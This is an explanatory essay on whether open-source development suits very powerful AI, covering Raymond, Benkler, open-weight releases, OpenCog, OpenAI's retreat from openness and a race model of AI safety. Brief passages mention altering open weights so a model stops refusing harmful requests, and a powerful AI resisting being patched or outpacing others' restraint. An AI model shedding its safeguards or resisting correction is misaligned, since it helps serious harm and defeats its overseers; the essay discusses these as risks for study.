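# Does open-source development still work when AI becomes very powerful, and what would have to change?

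## How open-source development works and what it depends on

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, use, change and pass on in code form. The best-known example is Linux, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware for other programs), which Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and thousands of people have since extended. By the end of the 1990s, Linux was a serious rival to Microsoft Windows, and Apache, another open project, was the leading program for serving web pages. Both grew without things that large software projects were thought to need, such as a single employer and secret code. AI developers have since borrowed the vocabulary of open source for models that people can download. Some of them argue that the same kind of public process should produce very powerful AI, including transformative AI, which would change society about as much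 as the industrial revolution did. Whether the process would still work for such AI depends on why it worked for software.

### How a project runs

The source code, the text that programmers write, is kept in a public archive. Nobody assigns the work. Someone who finds a fault or wants a feature studies the relevant code, writes a change and sends it to the maintainers, who control the official copy. They accept the change, ask for a better version or reject it. In a small project one maintainer reviews every change, while Linux has a hierarchy of reviewers with Torvalds at the top.

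Accepted changes reach users in releases. Eric Raymond (1997) recalls in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that in the early days of Linux, Torvalds sometimes released more than one new kernel in a day. Because this code was only half-tested, Torvalds numbered the versions so that users could choose between the last one he considered stable and the newest one, which carried a greater risk of bugs.

Open-source development depends legally on a licence. Copyright law by default forbids people to copy and change somebody else's program. An open-source licence lifts that ban for everyone in advance, so nobody can later shut the contributors out of the code they wrote. The licence also lets anyone start a fork, a separate version of the project that begins from the public copy. This possibility matters even when nobody acts on it, because a maintainer who ignores users for long enough can lose both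 users and contributors to a fork. A project can also change hands without a dispute. In June 1996 Raymond sent a batch of improvements to Carl Harris, the author of a mail program named popclient, learned that Harris had lost interest in the program, and took it over.

### Why openness might beat secrecy

Raymond's "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" describes two ways of building software. In the cathedral, a small closed group releases new versions rarely, because it believes that bugs are deep and that a few dedicated people need months to remove them. In the bazaar, developers release every new version to a crowd of strangers right away, because they believe what Raymond called Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people test a program and work on it, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds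 objected to an earlier wording, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

The mechanism behind the slogan starts with access to the code. Users who can't see the code report symptoms, usually without the background a developer needs to reproduce them, while users who can see it may report that a particular variable overflows under particular conditions, which is often most of the way to a fix. Harder bugs produce several symptoms, each with its own trail back to the cause, and nobody can tell from a symptom how hard its trail will be to follow. One expert who tries the trails in turn is as likely to start on a hard one as an easy one. A crowd trying them all at once will probably include someone who finds an easy one, even if the crowd's average skill is lower, and a quick release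 of the fix lets the others stop looking.

Large groups are hard to coordinate, though. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The number of possible conversations among N people is N(N − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of N, while the work they get done grows only in proportion to N. Raymond replies that Brooks assumed everybody talks to everybody. An open project typically has a core of one to three developers and a halo of testers and occasional contributors, often in the hundreds, who deal with the core and hardly at all with one another. With a core of 3 and a halo of 300, there would be 45,753 pairs if everyone had to confer, but there are only 303 links if each outsider talks to just one core member (300 plus the 3 pairs inside the core). However, everything then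 has to pass through the core developers, who have limited time.

Raymond tested his theory on popclient, which he renamed fetchmail. He released a new version at least every ten days or so, added everyone who wrote to him to a list of testers, and asked them about design decisions. The list grew to almost 300 people. One user, Harry Hochheiser, suggested the idea that Raymond regards as the program's turning point, and by 2000 some 800 people had contributed. This is fairly thin evidence, because fetchmail is one modest mail program, the theory's own author ran it, and there was no closed project to compare it with. Raymond also argues that a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed if Linus's law were false. But Linux might owe its stability to Torvalds's instinct for avoiding bugs and his conservative designs, both of which Raymond himself praises. Neither example shows whether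 the law still holds now that AI systems write and attack code.

In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, the law professor Yochai Benkler asks when volunteers should be able to outdo a company. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people organise work inside a firm when that costs less than buying it piece by piece on the market. Benkler adds a third option, peer production, in which many volunteers or firms choose their own tasks and share the result, without a common employer. By his reasoning, peer production should appear wherever it costs less than both the firm and the market.

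In Benkler's account, the saving comes mostly from better information. People know how good they are at a particular task, and how much they currently care about it, far better than any manager does, and neither a salary nor a job description captures this well. Choosing their own tasks lets them use that knowledge. Benkler also sees a gain from pooling. Suppose an engineer at firm 1 would be the best person to improve a program that firm 2 owns. Firm 2 will still use its own, weaker engineer unless the first engineer's advantage is worth more than the cost of bringing her in. Benkler writes the result as $P_{F1} + P_{F2} < P_{F1+2}$, meaning that two firms that keep their people and materials separate produce less than the same people and materials would in one open pool. The inequality holds only if coordinating the pool doesn't cancel out the gain.

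Benkler thinks the question of why people contribute unpaid is nearly trivial once each contribution is small, because fun, reputation or the prospect of consulting work is enough to motivate an evening's effort. The structure of the work is what limits peer production. The work has to be modular, so that people can do the parts independently, the parts have to be small enough that someone with little time can finish one, and combining them has to take little effort. NASA's clickworkers, volunteers who marked craters on pictures of Mars, met the last requirement with software that collated many people's markings and averaged out the errors. Linux meets it with managed review. Benkler concedes that if the work does not split finely enough, a firm that pays directly for effort may do better. He makes no claim about ordinary physical goods.

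Advocates of open AI tend to apply these arguments to AI unchanged. In *Collective Wisdom*, a post for the Linux Foundation, McCrosky (2025) says that open source gives outsiders the transparency they need to audit AI systems broadly, and that this improves safety and reliability. This applies Linus's law to models, but McCrosky offers little argument that the law carries over. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI* that the claim assumes that more people examining a model will find more flaws.

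### What the argument depends on

Raymond's and Benkler's accounts of open-source development together rely on roughly six conditions. Both writers discuss several of these only briefly, because software met them so easily in the 1990s.

Contributors need tools they can afford. Raymond observes that open projects almost never fail for lack of machines or office space, because a cheap PC and an internet connection are enough, and the one limiting resource is skilled attention. Benkler also starts from the falling price of computers, since human talent becomes the input that matters only once equipment is cheap. Powerful AI might break this condition because training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes far more compute, or processing power, than volunteers' own computers provide. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Howison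 which found that people coordinate successfully around open-source products only when these are cheap to run and distribute, and it argues that today's large models mostly do not meet this condition. Skilled attention may also stop being the scarce resource. If AI systems can do the programming and research, a company with more compute has more labour, and the advantage Benkler attributes to open projects, better matching of people to tasks, matters less.

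Open-source development depends on dividing work into parts that people can do separately. Someone can repair one part of a kernel, such as the code that runs a printer, without understanding the rest. Training a large model is closer to one long computation, in which any of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it given suitable hardware and software) may depend on any of the data, so there is no obvious part for a volunteer to do separately. Much of the work around a model can be divided, however. Lee and colleagues describe hobbyists and professionals who share datasets, evaluation methods and software for running models, which looks a lot like ordinary peer production.

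Linus's law also depends on the crowd being able to read what it inspects. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers. A person who downloads them can run and probe the model but generally cannot trace a bad answer to a line of code, because the weights contain no such line. Access to the weights does help researchers mount stronger attacks on a model and study its inner workings, as Lee and colleagues point out. But most outside reports about a model's behaviour describe symptoms, and Raymond found that kind of report the least useful.

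Raymond could recommend sloppy releases because a later release would correct them and they did little damage in the meantime. Powerful AI might break either condition. Developers can publish a better model but cannot recall the old weights from people who have copied them, which Lee and colleagues describe as a missing "undo button". Old versions of Linux stay in circulation too, but their flaws mostly hurt the people who run them, so those people want the patch. Someone who means to misuse a model would rather keep the flaw. They can also create one by altering the weights until the model no longer refuses any request, which removes the safeguards the developer trained into it to stop it from helping with serious harm. The damage could also be greater. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a fairly small circle of researchers needs and which others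 could use to find new toxins. If one misuse could kill a great many people, a correction in the next release would come too late.

Finally, dissatisfied users have to be able to afford a fork. A Linux user can copy the code for free and then needs programmers' time. A user of a downloadable model can also copy the weights for free and fine-tune them, which means training them further to change how the model behaves. But building the next, stronger model takes the data, the recipe and the money for another training run, so this condition might fail for powerful AI. Raymond also thinks that a crowd can test, debug and improve a program but can hardly originate one. Torvalds himself started by reusing code and ideas from Minix, a small operating system for teaching. In AI, the starting point comes from whoever pays for the first training run, and they can stop publishing their models.

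### Open weights and open-source AI

People call several different things "open". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners. People can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full details of how it was trained. The developer of a fully open model publishes its weights, training data, code and records of training. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that Meta released the weights and architecture of LLaMA-2, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and an account of its training methods, but no training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has released fully open models, which generally get less attention and use than the large companies' releases.

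*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is an attempt at a standard for open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the usual definition of open-source software, published it in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. These freedoms mean little without the material a developer would want for changing the system. For ordinary software, that is the source code. For a model, the definition lists the weights, the code for processing data and for training, and "data information". This last item is a compromise that lets a model count as open source without being fully open. A developer need not release the training data, only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (BigDATAwire, 2024).

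Zaitsev, one of the critics in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, objects that a system is not open source if its training data isn't freely available to everyone. Smith and colleagues record a more technical form of the objection, that training data serves as source code because the weights encode its statistical properties. Defenders of the definition cite copyright and privacy concerns. According to All Things Open, a site that covers open source, European Union law lets developers train on some material they may not redistribute, so requiring them to publish their training data would limit open-source models to smaller datasets and rule out any model built on private data such as medical records. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* welcomes the definition but adds that somebody will have to check individual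 systems, as well as their licences, for compliance.

Users also disagree about what a release should include. Lee and colleagues closely read 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found "purists", some of whom insist on having everything they would need to rebuild a model, and "pragmatists", who welcome any release they find useful, even if it includes only the weights.

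Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data are much less able to correct its mistakes. They can fine-tune a fault away, but they cannot trace it to the data that caused it. The missing data does little to prevent misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and alter it.

### Democratising AI, and aligning it

Companies often describe open releases as "democratising" AI. Seger and colleagues found that the word covers four aims:

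- Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, better internet access.
- Democratising development means helping a wider range of people to design, build and examine AI systems. Sharing models is one way to do it, and so are grants of compute, education and support for joint projects.
- Democratising benefits means spreading the wealth that AI companies accumulate. (Seger and colleagues write "profits"; *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), among others, renders it as "benefits".) States could do this through taxes. Firms could also sign a "windfall clause", a binding promise to donate part of their profits in any year in which these exceed, for instance, 1% of the world's economic output.
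- Democratising governance means bringing democratic procedures into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

Wider use, wider development, profit-sharing and democratic governance can conflict. If the public preferred to restrict access to a dangerous system, democratic governance would require the restriction, and fewer people could take part in development. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider use, development and profit-sharing are not good in themselves, and that the trade-offs among them should be settled through democratic governance. They also note that benefits can spread without access: a few designated users could run a drug-discovery tool while everyone gets the medicines. Publishing a model's weights widens use and development, but by itself does little to share profits or make governance more democratic.

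Linux does well on some parts of the same test and poorly on others. Anyone can use it, and anyone with the skill can work on it. Benkler remarks that small contributors to free software have made billions while the leaders of major projects have gained only honour. Nobody votes on what goes into the kernel. A user who disagrees with Torvalds can fork the code, taking a copy and developing it separately. This is a real check on him, but only people able to maintain a copy can use it. Where a fork is too expensive, as it may be for powerful AI, that check is missing and formal governance matters more.

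Decisions about AI also include what aims to build into it. An AI system is aligned with a person or group if it reliably acts as they intend, even in situations nobody foresaw during training. Achieving this is a technical problem that is still unsolved for very capable systems. Whom the system is aligned with is a separate question, because solving the technical problem could give a company, a government or a criminal a system that does exactly what they want.

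Smith and colleagues use the term "value-encoding power" for the ability to decide whose values a model reflects. In both open and closed projects, the people who choose the training data and the rules of use have this power. One of their examples is DeepSeek's AI, which users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Open weights give people who object a way to contest the developer's choice of values that a closed model does not, because they can try to train the behaviour out. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try to retrain the model in the same way, and no maintainer reviews that change before it takes effect.

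## OpenCog and OpenAI: two early plans to build general AI in the open

Two groups set out early to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in public. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. OpenCog, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded in 2008, is an open-source project much like the ones Raymond described. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that planned to give away its paid researchers' results. OpenCog has stayed open but never came close to the frontier, while OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models by the time it got there.

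### OpenCog and the distrust of elites

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give four main reasons for developing AGI in the open. They distrust self-appointed elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, even elites made up of "genuine saints". They expect the combined intelligence of many people to do better, and think an open project can draw on it most fully. They also want outside criticism. Citing Linus's law, they say that secret code rarely gets as much scrutiny as public code, and that outside theorists can't find flaws in a design they haven't seen. Finally, they doubt that secrecy would keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Somebody might subvert the leaders of a secret group or take its work by force, or a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel.

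Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that a terrorist group could fork an open AGI project and build something terrible. They answer that a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorists make little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working technology. But they say nobody can estimate how strong this effect is. They call their reasons for openness "qualitative", grant that there are also qualitative reasons against it, and don't attempt a rigorous case.

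Two of these arguments look weaker for powerful AI than for other technology. If terrorists mostly lack skill, an AI that supplies it removes the obstacle. The risk of theft or defection is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but publication gives would-be thieves the same system anyway. Publication does prevent one group from being the only one to have it. The case for openness therefore depends largely on whether exclusive control is more dangerous than universal access, which Goertzel and Pitt leave to intuition.

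Most of their paper lists nine ways to make an AGI more likely to be "Friendly", a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. They think nobody can guarantee Friendliness. A closed company could follow several of the nine just as well, such as giving the system stable goals or teaching it ethics in stages, but three depend much more on openness.

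They want developers to connect AGI closely to the "Global Brain", the combined system of people, computers and the internet. An AGI could learn ethics from many people at once, for instance by playing characters in online virtual worlds and getting feedback on its behavior. Developers could weight that feedback by how well other players accept the character, judging this by signs such as how often people return to talk to it. They could also use the internet to gather people's values and build these into the system's highest goals.

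Goertzel and Pitt also propose that the AI's values should come out of real discussion. They complain that the internet sorts people into like-minded groups and rewards short messages. They prefer a method used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. The result should blend people's views rather than average them, and everyone has to agree that it keeps enough of what matters to them. This is an unusually early proposal for governing an AI's aims democratically, but it includes no procedure for deciding what happens when people don't agree.

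The third proposal is a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one goes wrong the others can correct it. Volunteers might run copies on their own machines. Goertzel and Pitt compare this with Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which keep working as long as most participating computers behave as designed. They warn that an intruder could feed the network corrupting knowledge, and that one AGI could improve itself so fast that the others could no longer restrain it. The proposal also works better if the AGIs can read one another's minds fairly easily. OpenCog would have made this easier because it stored part of its knowledge in explicit logical form. The argument from outside scrutiny therefore suited OpenCog better than it suits today's models, whose weights people cannot read.

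Their last proposal is to build AGI sooner rather than later. As computers improve, ideas take less time to turn into working systems, so starting early would mean slower progress. That would give ethical theory more time to keep up before people who care little about ethics could rush ahead by "brute force". They were right to warn about brute force, since companies did come to build the leading AI systems with enormous amounts of computing power. An early start by a small open project did not slow those companies.

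OpenCog lost an important ally early. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI safety, had helped start the project, but by 2012 it preferred closed development, according to Goertzel and Pitt. Some years later, Goertzel still described OpenCog on his website as growing a lot, and its developers afterwards began a rewrite named OpenCog Hyperon. Neither version has become one of the leading AI systems. This is weak evidence against open development, because OpenCog also used a different technical approach from the one that succeeded, and nobody ran a closed OpenCog for comparison.

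### OpenAI's founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

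The founding statement followed in December. OpenAI would be a non-profit, would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", as quoted in Technology Decisions' *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation*. This stopped short of a promise to publish everything, and Goertzel noticed at the time that OpenAI had not committed to long-term openness. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, though people who adapted it would not have to share their versions.

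Levy asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used the technology. Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. Musk also said the best defence against misuse was to empower as many people as possible.

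This argument resembles Goertzel and Pitt's argument for a community of AGIs. It holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength, people can control them, and defending is about as easy as attacking. For example, a person with a helpful AI cannot do much against a released virus if making a vaccine takes a year.

OpenAI's plan was also narrower than OpenCog's in one respect. Outsiders would receive the results, but employees would do most of the work and managers would decide what they worked on, so it wasn't peer production. OpenAI could stop publishing whenever it liked, and the public would keep the old results but have no claim on the new ones.

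### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong worry, because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligent AI would be a better outcome than he expected. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes the basic principles of AI before finishing the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world would determine how soon that happens.

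The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that AI will have a "hard takeoff", going from much less intelligent than people to far more intelligent in perhaps a month, which would leave no time for many parties to acquire AIs that could check one another. The second is that the control problem, the technical side of alignment, is hard. Google can patch a map program that sends drivers over a cliff, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, the main worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense.

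He was more dismissive about concentrated power. He wrote that governments break up monopolies and software costs almost nothing to copy, and that even if the rich got better AI than everyone else, this would be far less bad than the destruction of humanity. Ranking the risks this way is reasonable if extinction is a serious possibility. But in expecting governments to step in, he assumes that they would notice in time and would not themselves be using AI to hold on to power.

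### The retreat

The essay reached OpenAI's founders quickly. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the link and asked for his counter-arguments, according to Internal Tech Emails. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded to the essay in an email that largely accepted its reasoning. Willison (2024) quotes a fuller text of the email, in which Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in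 the short and possibly the medium term.

So less than a month after the founding statement, OpenAI's research director was planning for openness to end. Of the four aims that companies call democratising AI, he dropped wider development and kept the sharing of benefits, but he proposed no mechanism for that sharing in the email. Anyone can check whether a laboratory has published its code, but a promise that everyone will benefit later is much harder to check or enforce.

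The first widely noticed departure from full publication came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for large-scale deception. It published a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had told journalists first and that such a unilateral decision "endangers the open publication norms" of language research, according to ACM SIGAI, the AI group of a computing society. The critics gave little credit to the fact that publishing in stages let OpenAI watch how people used each version and hold back the next one, even though it could not recall a version already released. This restores a little of the ability to correct mistakes that is lost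 when weights are released, provided that harm from a small version shows up early and that nobody else trains the large one in the meantime.

OpenAI's need for money also gave it a reason to become less open. According to a timeline it later published, OpenAI rejected Musk's demand for majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in 2017. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and that December he told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donations had not been meant to cover costs on that scale, and compute was the main growing expense. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit, which could take investment but limited investors' returns. Investors who pay for a training run have an obvious reason not to let competitors get the result for free. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of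 its main language models with GPT-3 in 2020, though it released an open-weight model again in 2025.

Musk later sued OpenAI and, as Fortune (2024) reported, called it a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. OpenAI replied by publishing Sutskever's email and said Musk had understood that the mission did not mean open-sourcing AGI. Both sides chose their documents to win a lawsuit, so neither account is neutral. The email does show that safety was a reason for closing before OpenAI needed billions of dollars. It can't show which reason mattered more by 2019, when safety and the need for money both favored closing.

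### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the first long academic treatment of the question in 2017, after a draft had circulated in 2016. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers how openness affects the control problem and what Bostrom calls the political problem, which is getting the people or institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good.

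His main worry is that openness makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, only compute and data separate the competitors. Suppose the leading laboratory needs six months to install and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works. It can take those months if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, somebody less careful would overtake it. A control method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. A safe laboratory with a long lead can accept the slowdown for a while, but it may not be able to if its rivals are close behind.

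Bostrom also doubts that AIs would keep one another in check if there were many of them. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them, and competition among AIs might do as little to protect people. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories that reuse the same code may copy the same flaw into every system. And if some future technology makes attacking much easier than defending, each additional independent party makes an attack more likely.

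Bostrom thinks openness does help with the political problem, as Musk hoped, by making it less likely that one small group takes all the benefits. If hardware is scarce and the algorithms are public, influence goes to whoever can buy hardware, which mostly means today's governments and wealthy companies. If the missing piece is an idea, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a toy model in which building AI takes a certain number of key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within some period. Seven researchers working together then have about a 52% chance of finding each one. If each group must find all three by itself, the team succeeds 14% of the time and the lone researcher 0.1%, a ratio of about 140 to 1. If two of the ideas are public, the figures are 52% and 10%, about 5 to 1.

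His verdict differs by what a laboratory is open about.

Sharing source code and science (algorithms and research findings) is good in the near term, because new techniques spread faster and cost nothing extra to copy. Near the creation of very advanced AI, they become the riskiest things to share, because sharing them makes the race between developers closer. A laboratory could therefore start out open and close later, which is roughly what Sutskever proposed. Bostrom pointed out that a policy the laboratory can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. That commitment was one of the main reasons to want openness, and OpenAI's history closely fits his concern.

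He treated data much like code, with the added difficulty of protecting people's privacy. He also thought many datasets matter for only one application and do little for AI research in general. This second view has held up less well, since developers now train general models on text and images from nearly everywhere.

Safety techniques and risk analyses are the only things he calls "unambiguously good" to share, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because developers get plenty of feedback about their AI's capabilities but much less about its safety, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. However, outsiders need access to a powerful system to test a control method on it, which makes it hard to avoid revealing too much.

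Openness about capabilities, including forecasts of progress, has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare and helps governments judge when they might want to take over a project, but it may also make rivals race harder. He generally welcomes openness about goals, plans and governance, because it favours projects whose aims many people share, and because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

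Krakovna (2016) argues in *Clopen AI* that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because rebuilding a system from its description is hard. She suggests that a laboratory could publish the code that defines an AGI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then check whose values the system serves without being able to run it. This assumes that the objective is in a separate, readable piece of code. A modern language model has no such code that determines how it will act, so outsiders can at best read the developer's written rules and test whether the model follows them.

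### A race between two teams

Bostrom's claim about close races draws on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

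Precautions can set a team back by at most 1 point, so a large $\mu$ means skill mostly decides the race, while a small $\mu$ means a team can win by taking risks. Enmity, $e$, measures how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

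If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose the same safety level $s$, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1 - e)$, so the team gains $se\varepsilon/\mu$. It also takes an expected loss of $\varepsilon/2$, because in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when $s = \mu/(2e)$. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

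When each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rival's, in equilibrium it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with $e = 1$, that is half of $x$. A weak team takes large risks because it was unlikely to win with a careful design. This also affects strong teams, because when weaker teams take less care, the scores lie closer together (between 0 and 0.5 when $\mu = 1$, instead of across a range of 1), and a small cut in safety is twice as likely to change who wins. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

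If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and only its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$, matters. It chooses $s = \Delta/e$, again up to 1. For example, if its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses $s = 0.4$. The runner-up could win only by lowering its own $s$ to 0.2, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would undercut it.

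The general formulas for the risk of disaster are:

- If nobody knows any capability, $1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$ when $\mu < en$, and 0 otherwise.
- If each team knows only its own, $1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$ when $\mu < en - e + 1$, and $\frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ otherwise.
- If everyone knows everything, $1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ when $\mu < e$. Otherwise add $\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$ to this.

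Putting in some numbers gives these risks:

| Teams | Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Nobody knows | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More skill and less enmity always reduce the risk. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because it becomes very unlikely that every team is weak enough to gamble.

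Ignorance is the safest state in every row. Bostrom cites the model as a reason to think openness about capabilities could make a race worse, but the numbers support this only in part. If teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the second row but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that ignorance was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. But a real laboratory presumably knows a fair amount about its own progress, so ignorance may not be an option. If it isn't, whether laboratories should publish their capabilities depends on how hostile they are to one another.

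The model doesn't include publishing code, but one can guess how to represent it. Shared code lets more teams compete and brings their capabilities closer together, which resembles a smaller $\mu$. With two hostile teams and all capabilities known, halving $\mu$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 67% to 83%. But Bostrom suggests that a firm commitment to share the results would create goodwill, which means lower enmity $e$. When all capabilities are known, five teams with half the enmity face almost the same risk as two teams with full enmity, about 67%. So the model doesn't settle whether openness is dangerous on balance. In the model, the answer depends on whether rivals believe the promise to share.

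The table's percentages depend heavily on some of the model's assumptions and are not an estimate of the real risk. The model assumes that an AI built without any precautions always causes a disaster. If it did so one time in ten, the risk could never exceed 10%, though teams would also have less reason to be careful. The model also assumes that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, whereas some safety work, such as making a system follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. All teams judge the danger correctly, share the same level of enmity, and choose without negotiating. Overconfident teams would probably do worse than the table shows, and teams that could make and verify agreements would do better. Armstrong and colleagues list less precise information, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time as possible refinements.

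For open AI, the race model's most important omission is misuse after release. It covers only the race to build the first system, and includes only the winner's precautions. Once a laboratory publishes an AI model, every user makes their own decisions about safety, and the least careful of them can cause the disaster.

Critics of OpenAI made the argument about close races without mathematics. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind, however dangerous by itself, was more dangerous with a credible close competitor, and that OpenAI's publications would help create more competitors who might care less about safety. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. But this objection applies to founding a rival laboratory as much as to publishing, and OpenAI was still in the race after it became more secretive.

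### Leaked algorithms and costly training runs

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he is neutral about banning open-weight models. He explains that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had imagined AI as algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become their own frontier laboratory. He now writes that people can use an open-weight model but not improve it, which he finds less frightening.

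Alexander's 2015 essay supports his account. It compares open AI with instructions for an atomic bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and it supposes that going from human intelligence to superintelligence might take little more than adding a zero to the line of code that sets the number of simulated neurons. The essay therefore considers scale, but it assumes that scaling up requires no significant extra hardware. Others did take hardware into account. Sutskever's unscrupulous actor needed an overwhelming amount of it, and Bostrom asked what would follow if it turned out to be the bottleneck. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. Hibbard had petitioned for open-source AI and feared secret, large-scale projects more than open-source ones.

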